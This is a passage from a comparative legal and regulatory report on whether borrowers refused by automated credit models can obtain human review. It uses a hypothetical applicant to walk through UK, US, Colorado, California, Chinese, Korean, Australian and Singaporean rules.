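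If an officer had genuinely reviewed Dana's refusal before it went out, Article 22C would not protect her. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives a right to a review even then, but it doesn't apply in the UK. Dana would have to use the FCA's complaints rules, which Buzzacott's *The FCA’s approach to AI* lists among the existing rules relevant to AI. Whether the officer genuinely reviewed her file therefore matters more in the UK than it now does in Germany.

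### How general financial rules reach the model

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the solvency of banks and insurers, do not propose AI-specific rules. Addleshaw Goddard reports that they think their existing frameworks can handle the risks. Three of those frameworks are most relevant to Dana's case.

| Framework | What it does | Status and start date | What a supervisor could ask Dana's bank |
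|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Makes named managers personally answerable for parts of the business | Binding law; banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 | Who was responsible for automated lending, and what did that person do to prevent errors? |
| Consumer Duty | Requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | Binding FCA rules; since July 2023 for products on sale, July 2024 for older ones | Does the bank refuse people returning from parental leave more often than others with the same salary? |
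| SS1/23 | Sets out how banks should practise model risk management | PRA supervisory statement, not a rule; since 17 May 2024 | Who tested the credit model and its income data independently? |

Under the senior managers regime, a regulator can penalise a manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The head of lending at Dana's bank cannot read thousands of refusals, so to protect herself she would want evidence that somebody had tested the income software, that she would hear about an unusual rise in refusals, and that staff knew when to stop the system. The regime gives her a personal reason to organise oversight but leaves the method to her. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), senior managers must understand enough to challenge what their staff tell them, but the FCA doesn't expect them to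 master every technical detail.

The Consumer Duty applies to automated decisions as well as human ones, as TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) stresses to insurers. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to monitor customer outcomes. Suppose Dana's bank refuses 20% of applicants on a steady salary and 45% of equally well-paid applicants who have just returned from parental leave. A monthly comparison of the two groups would reveal the gap. Having staff read every refusal would not excuse the bank if it kept treating these parents badly.

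The duty can also require human contact. Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* warns that automation becomes a risk when it removes the nuance of human support, particularly for vulnerable customers. For example, a recently widowed borrower may need to speak to a person even if the model has assessed her loan correctly.

Under SS1/23, a bank should list its models, rank them by importance and complexity, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor them in use. A validator who compared the income data with a sample of real payslips could have caught the fault that lost Dana her loan. The statement covers banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Many smaller lenders and all insurers are outside its scope, though insurers face separate solvency rules on models.

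### What the FCA says about human reviewers

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI, including 20 short case studies. The examples create no new requirements and don't prescribe a single model of oversight, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They also cover tools that help staff make decisions, so they are relevant even when an employee makes the final decision.

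The FCA is wary of treating human review as the main defence. Lewis Silkin reports that the regulator has warned that adding human review doesn't automatically reduce risk. Manual checks may give firms false comfort while the model's faults remain, and they can turn into box-ticking. Mondaq adds that a firm that depends on people to catch bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it uses it. At Dana's bank, software that recognises parental-leave pay would work better than having ten more officers read refusals.

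The FCA counts clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers as good practice. Compliance, risk and audit teams need the expertise to challenge an AI system and the authority to intervene. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm whose chatbot used a live list of signs of vulnerability to flag customers who might need a human adviser.

Several of the poor examples involve organisational failures more than technical ones. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate an issue or challenge a decision. The Paypers reports that other firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

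### What MPs and the Mills Review asked for

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, criticised the regulators in January 2026 for waiting to see how AI developed. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what assurance senior managers must have. It also called for stress tests built around AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer traces the October examples to a commitment the FCA made in March in response to a committee recommendation. The FCA met the deadline, but examples that create no requirements give firms less certainty than detailed guidance could.

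The FCA's board commissioned Sheldon Mills, an outgoing executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His review, published on 6 July 2026, found the regulatory framework still fit for purpose and made seven priority recommendations, according to Mondaq's *The Mills Review* (2026). It also called for a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation of the framework (Freshfields, 2026). The fit-for-purpose finding is weaker support for the status quo than it sounds, because the review team had already called it premature to recommend major changes to regulation or law in the project's opening engagement paper, the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026).

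National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one of the Mills Review's seven recommendations was for the FCA to use AI agents in its own supervision. Another was a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial skills. The FCA is acting on six of the seven but chose to build on existing work instead of creating that service. It will also review the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity but leave the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026).

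The review's most useful contribution on human oversight is a scale of five levels of AI autonomy. As autonomy increases, the person's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An operator runs the AI and asks for help when she wants it. An approver resembles a human in the loop but signs off only the key steps, so the AI may do a lot between approvals. An observer monitors the AI while it carries out and logs approved actions. A bank can use the scale to describe what its staff do, but not to determine which level is safe for refusing a loan.

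### Can firms tell how much oversight is enough?

Supporters of the British approach say it is flexible. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), argued that AI is evolving faster than traditional regulation. The FCA can revise its examples without going to Parliament, whereas the EU needed an amending regulation to move the AI Act's start date. Because the FCA judges outcomes, it can also act on harm from an old scoring model or a new AI agent without first deciding whether either meets a legal definition of AI.

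The flexible approach has sometimes been slow. When the FCA and the Bank of England published a discussion paper on AI in 2022, firms were already unsure how AI fitted into existing rules, according to A-Team Insight. The FCA's examples followed four years later. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, an industry body's response to Mills, still asked for clarity on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply to particular uses. Some of TheCityUK's members wanted non-binding worked examples, while others wanted further clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

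Guessing wrong about how much oversight is enough can be expensive for a firm. *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026), published the day after the examples appeared, reported lawyers' warnings of tougher supervision and enforcement over failings at more than 200 companies. A small lender that checks a 2% sample of its refusals, for example, has no official figure to compare that with, and may learn that 2% was too little only after customers have been harmed.

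The regulators say that no single arrangement suits every firm, and that each should match its controls to the risk. They accept that firms need more clarity and have chosen to provide it through examples. According to Legal 500, Rathi told the Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the FCA is not seeking new powers over AI for now. The FCA also says its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, which should help it spot faults that individual firms overlook.

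This answer is reasonable for a large bank that measures how its customers fare, but less convincing for firms that don't. Legal 500 reports that in the Bank of England and FCA survey of October 2026, controls on data risks before deployment were more common than ongoing monitoring and review. For highly material systems bought from outside, 81% of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. If Dana's bank had relied on a supplier's assurance that its income software worked, it would not have found out about the parents it was refusing.

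## Does a refused borrower in the United States have a right to human review?

US federal law gives a refused borrower a right to know the reasons, but no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. Bank supervisors want experts to challenge a lender's models, which helps individual borrowers only indirectly. Colorado law goes further by letting residents ask for human review of an automated refusal from 1 January 2027, although a court order has suspended enforcement.

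### The adverse action notice

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This adverse action notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or scored too low.

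If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires the lender to name the credit bureau that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the borrower that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. If she disputes an entry, the credit bureau must investigate it, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider the loan.

Suppose Dana had applied to an American bank. Her notice might say "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a phrase from Regulation B's sample form. She knows what she earns, so she would suspect a mistake. Her credit report would not show it, because the bank's own software misread her statements. She could call the bank or reapply with payslips, and a sensible lender would listen, but neither statute requires the bank to have an employee review her file. Some mortgage systems refer difficult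 applications to a human underwriter before the decision, but not at the borrower's request.

### What the consumer bureau withdrew

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, once gave lenders advice on algorithms. Stapleton and Bomberger (2026), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services*, describe two of its circulars. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders had to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal even when a complex algorithm had made it, and that they could not use an algorithm whose refusals they could not explain specifically and accurately. In Circular 2023-03, it added that a lender could not tick a reason on the sample form that was not the real one.

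The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with other guidance dating back to 2011. It said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced compliance burdens, and that it wanted to do less enforcement.

The withdrawal did not change ECOA or Regulation B, so a lender with an opaque model must still give the applicant specific reasons. But lenders no longer have a clear warning about the sample form, which many use unmodified because it serves as a safe harbour. Suppose a model lowers Dana's score mainly because she shops at the same discount stores as people who defaulted, and the lender ticks "income insufficient" as the nearest item on the form. Under the 2023 circular, that was clearly wrong. Today the lender might argue that the form protects it, and Dana would answer that the regulation requires the principal reasons. She has the better argument, but the federal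 agency best placed to make it for her has said it wants to bring fewer cases.

### How bank supervisors get at the model

Federal bank supervisors have long treated human oversight as part of model risk management. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

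Like the UK's SS1/23, SR 11-7 called for banks to keep a model inventory, have models independently validated and monitor them. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. According to Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy that compared the old and new texts, SR 11-7 was addressed to banking organisations of any size that the agencies supervised.

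The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and says challengers need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Much the same qualities make human review of a single decision meaningful, but here they apply to people who examine the whole model.

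The agencies also weakened the guidance in other ways. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with complex models. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. Under a footnote, the agencies can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A supervisor could therefore step in if a bad credit model threatened the bank with large losses, but wrongly refusing creditworthy people like Dana seldom poses that threat.

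The agencies also rescinded older documents, which Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists. One was the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models, the kind of model that refused Dana. Its appendix covered both legal compliance and the bank's soundness.

The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. The guidance still covers other AI models that use statistical or similar methods to produce estimates.

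The guidance could cover only some of the software used on a single loan application. It covers the model that gave Dana a 12% probability of default. The mistake arose in the software that read her bank statements, which may be out of scope if it runs on a generative model. A careful validator would still catch some of these faults, because banks should assess the quality of a model's inputs under the guidance. The definition of a model also excludes simple fixed rules, so the guidance does not call for validation of a rule that automatically rejects a whole class of applicants.

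Leaving generative AI out of the guidance can be defended, because validators can compare a credit model's predictions with actual defaults but have no equally simple test for an agent that collects documents, writes to the customer and changes its plan along the way. But banks now have no common federal standard for the systems that can do the most without a person. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to sort this out themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

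The US Treasury's guidelines on AI do not give a refused borrower a right to a human reviewer. PYMNTS's *Treasury Sets New AI Guardrails for Banks and FinTechs* reports that the Treasury's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework came with a report on responsible innovation. The two documents emphasise managing risks throughout a system's life, board oversight, and documentation, which is mostly what this report calls human-in-command oversight. A bank that follows the framework should be able to show who approved its lending model and how it measures the risks.

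### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

State attorneys general can also act on a faulty lending model under laws that don't mention AI. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. Stapleton and Bomberger report that she accused Earnest of violating ECOA and the state's Consumer Protection Act, in part by failing to prevent unequal outcomes from its underwriting algorithms.

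Earnest's model assessed individual applicants using the "cohort default rate", the average rate of loan default among people who attended a particular college. Two people with the same income and debts could therefore get different results because of where they had studied. The attorney general concluded that using this rate led to racial discrimination. She also found that "knockout rules", which automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card (the US permit for permanent residence), discriminated by national origin.

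Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the cohort default rate and the immigration criteria. It also had to improve its corporate governance, its written policies, and the testing and training of its underwriting models.

These terms mostly concern the system as a whole. That suits the problem, because an employee reviewing a single file might have thought a low score reasonable for a college with a high default rate. The knockout rules were easier to spot because anyone who read them could see whom they excluded, but reviewers who had to apply them could not have helped those applicants.

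### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed its first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205 (the Colorado AI Act), in May 2024. The act would have let a person appeal a harmful decision, with human review if technically feasible. It would also have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination through risk management programmes and impact assessments.

The act never took effect. Lawmakers delayed it from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. By then, the original act had drawn a lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules* (Luitel, 2026) reports that the replacement dropped most of the duties that business groups had called unworkable but kept the rights that an ordinary person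 could use.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in fields including lending and insurance. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A refused borrower can then ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the lender must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

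Under the statute, the human reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, such as Dana's bank statements, and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the result. An outside developer that supplied the system for such decisions must give the lender instructions for human review where applicable.

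The borrower can also have wrong personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. In Colorado, Dana could make the bank correct its record of her salary but not change the 12%. She would need the human review to get the model run again.

Having an employee approve each refusal does not exempt a lender from Colorado's law. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) makes this point about employers, and the same definition applies to lenders. Colorado's right is therefore closer to the one in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive than to the one in UK law, which protects Dana only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the first decision. Lenders may still dispute whether the law covers cases where an officer reaches the same conclusion independently of the score. Witnesses disagreed on this at the state's October hearing, according to Legal 500's *Colorado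 ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

"Commercially reasonable" is the weakest part of the right. Under the 2024 act, the test was whether human review was technically possible, but the new act also lets a company weigh the cost. The Colorado Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026 that limit this excuse. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines to review a decision must justify its refusal with specific evidence.

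On these factors, Dana's bank would struggle to justify turning her away. An employee could compare her statements with the recorded salary in perhaps fifteen minutes, and a €10,000 loan is at stake. A shop that refuses thousands of customers a $60 instalment plan would have a stronger case.

### How Colorado treats banks and their notices

The 2024 act would have exempted banks from many of its provisions only if they were subject to federal or other rules at least as strict. Banks would have had trouble relying on the new federal model risk guidance to qualify, since it sets no enforceable requirements. The 2026 law has no general exemption for banks. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms. It does not cover fraud prevention or identity checks, so Dana could not have used it to demand a review if the software had rejected her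 because her face did not match her passport photograph.

A lender must send its explanation of an adverse outcome within 30 days. It can use its federal adverse action notice if the notice also contains what Colorado requires, including the role of the automated system and the borrower's right to ask for a review.

The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade body, objected to the overlap with federal law. In its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026), it called Colorado's requirements substantially broader than those of comparable laws. AFSA was more positive about the August draft rules. In its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), it welcomed a timetable for companies to acknowledge a consumer's request within ten days and resolve it within forty-five.

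The state's notice could tell a borrower more, although duplicate notices cost money and can confuse people. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required a lender to identify any inference about the borrower that contributed to the refusal, and the data behind it. The department revised the draft in October before it adopted the final rules. Under the August wording, Dana might have learned from her notice that the bank had inferred her salary from three months of payments. She would then have recognized her parental leave as the problem, whereas "income insufficient" only gives her a reason to be suspicious.

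### California's definition of human involvement

California's rules on automated decision-making technology come under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. Companies must comply with them from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's law takes effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

The California rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including whether to provide a loan. They do not apply if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. An officer who confirms eighty refusals without examining them would fail the second condition, even if her job description gave her full authority.

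A company that uses covered technology must generally let people opt out of it, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Either way, a person would become involved if the customer asked.

Most people who apply for a personal loan will not benefit from the California rules. The state's privacy act exempts much credit reporting and any personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on how financial institutions handle customers' information. The exemption depends on the data rather than the type of company, so a bank must still apply the rules to its own job applicants, for example. Because the federal law concerns personal and household finance, a sole trader who borrows for her business may also have rights under the California rules. In *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor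 expects Colorado to influence AI policy more widely because its law covers data that California exempts.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | An automated output materially influences the decision | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| If a qualified person makes every decision | The rules still apply if the output influences her | The rules do not apply |
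| What the customer can ask for | Human review, as far as commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal; the company can choose which to offer |
| Banks | No general exemption | No exemption for banks as such, but most data on personal loans is exempt |

### Federal attempts to override the states

Stapleton and Bomberger report that the US Senate voted down a proposal in July 2025 to pause the enforcement of state and local AI laws. President Trump then ordered the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to identify such laws and challenge them in court. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), Colorado probably replaced its 2024 act in response to this pressure. The order does not cancel any state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

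The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's original act in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. Luitel explains that the parties agreed to a court order that also covers the replacement law. The order bars Colorado's attorney general from investigating or punishing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) noted on 27 November that there was no guarantee xAI would do so.

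A successful challenge to Colorado's law would not necessarily protect lenders from cases like the one against Earnest. The Massachusetts attorney general based that case on ECOA, a federal law, and on a consumer protection statute that applies to lenders whether or not they use AI.

The court order matters more to borrowers in Colorado than it would in most states, because only the attorney general can enforce the new law and borrowers gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. If Dana asks for a review in January 2027 while the order is still in force, the bank is legally required to consider her request, but the state cannot penalise it for ignoring her, even after the order ends.

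## What do regulators in Asia and Australia require?

China and South Korea give borrowers who are refused loans statutory rights against automated decisions. Australia makes lenders disclose that they automate such decisions, but gives customers no right to a review. Singapore, Hong Kong, India and Japan rely mostly on guidance, and their privacy laws have no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. The table is ordered roughly from binding rules to discussion only.

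| Jurisdiction | Main texts | Status | Who must review what, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Personal Information Protection Law; 2020 internet lending measures | Binding | Bank staff check applications that meet the bank's own triggers; a customer can refuse a decision made by a machine alone |
| South Korea | Credit information law; privacy law; AI Basic Act | Binding | The lender explains, corrects and recalculates on request; people supervise high-impact AI |
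| South Korea | Financial AI guideline, June 2026 | Guidance | Staff take the final decision |
| Australia | Privacy Act, new duty from 10 December 2026 | Binding | Nobody has to review a decision; the firm discloses automation in its privacy policy |
| Singapore | AI risk management guidelines, October 2026 | Guidance, phased in to October 2028 | The firm sets human oversight according to risk |
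| Hong Kong | Two circulars on generative AI, 2024 | Guidance | Staff check certain outputs before customers rely on them; bank customers can ask for a review |
| India | FREE-AI committee report, August 2025 | Recommendations | People would oversee medium-risk and high-risk uses |
| Japan | AI discussion paper, March 2026 | Discussion | No duty to review |

### China: refusing a machine's decision

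China's general privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, took effect on 1 November 2021. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on her rights and interests. She can also refuse to accept a decision made by automated means alone. The same article requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and forbids firms from using them to give customers unreasonably different prices or terms. An insurer can presumably still charge riskier customers more, but it would need a reason connected with the risk.

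The Chinese right differs from the one in the GDPR, which the EU's Court of Justice treats as a general ban with three exceptions. A Chinese bank can automate its refusals until a customer objects. After that, the bank can't rely on her consent or on the automation being necessary for the contract, because Article 24 has no such exceptions.

The law is less clear about what the bank must do next. If the bank only cancelled the rejection, Dana would still have no loan. The sensible reading is that an employee must now decide on her application, since she objected only to the machine deciding alone. But Article 24 doesn't state that duty or set a standard for what the employee must look at. If the bank rejects her request, Article 50 lets her sue.

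The law also makes firms assess the effect on individuals before they automate decisions, and keep the assessment for at least three years.

### China: manual checks on internet loans

Chinese banks have a second duty, which doesn't depend on the customer objecting. The banking regulator's interim measures on commercial banks' internet loans took effect on 17 July 2020, the day they were published (蔡, 刁 and colleagues, 2020, *互联网贷款新规如何影响消费金融行业？*). They apply to loans that a bank handles online with the help of risk models. The definition in the May 2020 draft, quoted in *守得云开见月明，互联网贷款规定终现真身* (宛, 权 and 夏), covers the process from automatic acceptance of the application, through risk assessment and approval, to management of the loan after payment.

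The measures cap unsecured credit for personal consumption at 200,000 yuan per borrower, for no longer than a year if the borrower repays it all at the end, according to 艾福睿's *《商业银行互联网贷款管理暂行办法》正式发布，影响几何？*, a commentary on the final text. Dana's €10,000 loan is roughly 80,000 yuan, so it would fall within the limits if she repaid it in instalments.

Under the measures, a bank must have a manual verification process to supplement automatic approval by its models. It must define the conditions that prompt a manual check, called escalation triggers, and the procedure staff follow. China is unusual in requiring escalation triggers by regulation.

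The bank chooses the triggers itself, though. Dana's bank could have staff review every application in which the recorded salary falls sharply for a few months, which would have caught hers. But the measures are mainly about credit risk, and a bank that cares only about bad loans could choose triggers that flag doubtful approvals and hardly any refusals. Its manual review would then rarely help someone like her.

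Later rules made banks do more of the lending work themselves. Many Chinese internet loans come through technology platforms, which find the borrowers and may also supply data and models. A notice of 15 July 2022 requires lenders to carry out identity checks, credit approval and contract signing independently and effectively, and to obtain complete and accurate data for their risk assessments. The notice also applies to consumer finance companies, car finance companies and trust companies. 权, 朱 and colleagues (2022), in *解码互联网贷款新通知释放的监管讯号*, expected it to affect most loans that involve a platform.

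This independence requirement addresses the problem in the *SCHUFA* case, where a lender left the real decision to an outside company. But a bank can comply by running its own model, so "independent" approval does not have to involve a person.

China revised its general rules on personal and business loans in February 2024. According to *新版“贷款三个办法”对互联网贷款的影响* (权, 朱 and colleagues, 2024), lenders must comply with both these general rules and the special rules on internet loans. The revision therefore did not remove the requirement for manual checks.

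### South Korea: explanation, correction and a new score

South Korea's credit information law gives Dana the remedy that best fits her case. Article 36-2 covers automated evaluation, which the law defines as an assessment of a person without any employee's involvement. Customers can use it against credit scoring companies and many lenders.

BC Card's *자동화평가 결과에 대한 설명요구서*, the Korean card company's form for requesting an explanation of automated evaluation results, sets out what customers can do. They can ask whether the company used automated evaluation and, if so, what the result was, which main criteria it applied and what kind of data it was based on. They can then submit information they think would improve the result. They can also have the company correct or delete wrong data and recalculate the result.

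Dana would learn from the explanation that the bank had used her parental-leave pay. She would then send in her payslips and demand a new calculation, and the model would return 5%.

The borrower gets a recalculation, which need not involve a person judging her application. That is enough if the data were wrong, but it does little for a borrower whose data are correct and whose circumstances the model handles badly. For example, someone who has just moved home after ten years abroad may have a good salary but almost no local credit history, and rerunning the model on the same data will give her the same poor score. She can submit foreign bank records as favourable information, but they help only if the model or someone at the bank can use them.

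The company may refuse a request in four situations, according to the BC Card form:

- Another law contains a special provision.
- Granting the request would make it difficult to set up or maintain the financial relationship.
- The correction that the customer wants is untrue.
- The customer has used these rights three or more times over the same transaction.

The second ground is broad enough to cause disputes, because a lender could claim that nearly any change to its scoring makes lending difficult.

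### South Korea: the general privacy law

Article 37-2 of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 15 March 2024, provides a second set of rights. It covers decisions by completely automated systems, including AI, that significantly affect a person's rights or duties. Hwawoo's *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치기준」 행정예고* (2024), a law firm's note, lists rights to refuse the decision, have it explained and ask for a review. Where the credit information law has a specific rule, that rule takes precedence.

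Korea's rules are more precise than China's about what happens after someone refuses an automated decision. Under the enforcement decree, the firm must either stop applying the decision or process the case again with human involvement, unless it has a legitimate reason not to.

However, the right to refuse has large exceptions. According to the English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, it does not apply to decisions made under three of the law's grounds for using personal data: the person's consent, a legal provision or obligation, and the making or performance of a contract with that person. Applying for a loan is a step towards a contract, so Dana's bank could normally rely on the third ground, an exception that Chinese banks do not have. She would keep her right to an explanation but lose the stronger right to refuse.

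### South Korea: loan screening as high-impact AI

The AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, has applied since 22 January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes judgements or evaluations that have a major effect on a person's rights and duties, such as recruitment and loan screening. The category serves much the same purpose as the EU's high-risk list, but the Korean duties already apply, while the EU's do not apply until December 2027.

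A guideline for operators of high-impact AI, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, devotes a chapter to their five main duties. Operators must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep safety documents and arrange for people to manage and supervise the system. The explanation should cover the final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data. The Act requires people to supervise the system but doesn't require an employee to approve each loan.

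It is less certain which banks have these duties. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a law firm's introduction to the Act, explains that the duties apply to AI businesses that provide high-impact or certain other kinds of AI, whether they develop the AI or use it in their services. A bank that builds a scoring model and offers automated loans to the public looks like such a business, but one that buys a model for its own staff to consult might argue that it is only the supplier's customer. The EU's AI Act avoids most of this argument by giving deployers their own duties.

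The Act's definition of AI may also be hard to apply. Choi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, translate it as the electronic implementation of human intellectual capabilities such as learning, reasoning and judgement. A neural network that learns from millions of loans plainly qualifies, but a scorecard that adds points for salary and subtracts them for missed payments is harder to classify, even though it may reject the same applicants. For now, the uncertainty poses little financial risk to lenders, because the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and the maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000.

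### South Korea: staff take the final decision

Guidance from the Financial Services Commission (FSC), Korea's main financial policy body, goes further than the country's legislation. The FSC presented a revised AI guideline to financial holding companies, card companies and others on 18 June 2026, according to its *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026). The guideline took effect four days later and contains seven principles, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026).

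One of the guideline's principles, which Shin & Kim's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026) describes as human intervention, is that employees make the final decision and are responsible for it. The guideline also divides responsibility for AI among a firm's managers, up to the chief executive, and says firms should put customers' interests first.

Read literally, the principle requires human-in-the-loop oversight of every loan, and Dana's one-minute refusal would breach it. That reading is hard to reconcile with the credit information law, which allows lenders to evaluate people without involving an employee and gives those people rights afterwards. On a softer reading, which is closer to human-in-command, staff must set the lending policy and answer for its results, but a model may apply the policy to individual cases. A bank that follows the softer reading breaks no law, because a guideline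 can't override a statute, but its supervisor could still question its approach.

The guideline could also weaken borrowers' position. If Korean banks respond by having an officer click "confirm" on every refusal, they may argue that an employee took part in the decision, so borrowers' rights under the credit information law no longer apply.

### Australia: disclosure without review

A 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to describe automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The duty applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to use a person's information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. The decision must also be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests, such as their access to an important service.

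The policy must then state what kinds of personal information the program uses. It must also distinguish the kinds of decisions the program makes alone from those in which it plays a substantial part.

The Australian rule covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank can't avoid it by having an officer confirm each refusal, because the score would still be directly related to the officer's decision. But the rule requires much less of the bank, which updates one document for all its customers and need not send Dana a separate notice, explain her 12% or have anyone look at her file.

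A loan applicant might read in an Australian bank's privacy policy that it uses "income and transaction data" to decide on personal loans by computer. She could not learn from the policy that the bank had recorded her own income incorrectly. She can use the Privacy Act's older right to have inaccurate personal information corrected, but she first has to suspect the mistake. In 2023 the Australian government accepted a proposal to let people request meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but the 2024 amendment to the Act did not include it.

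The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and most pension funds, focuses on the risks AI poses to the firms themselves. Its 2026 letter to the industry about AI sets out what APRA expects but, unlike its prudential standards, is not binding. The standard on operational risk, CPS 230, has applied since 1 July 2025 and requires firms to control the risks from their systems and important suppliers. This includes AI, although the standard does not mention it.

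Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, like the UK's senior managers regime, makes named executives answerable for parts of their firm. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers since March 2025. Neither regime gives Dana a right to have a person review her refusal.

### Singapore: oversight in proportion to risk

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk.

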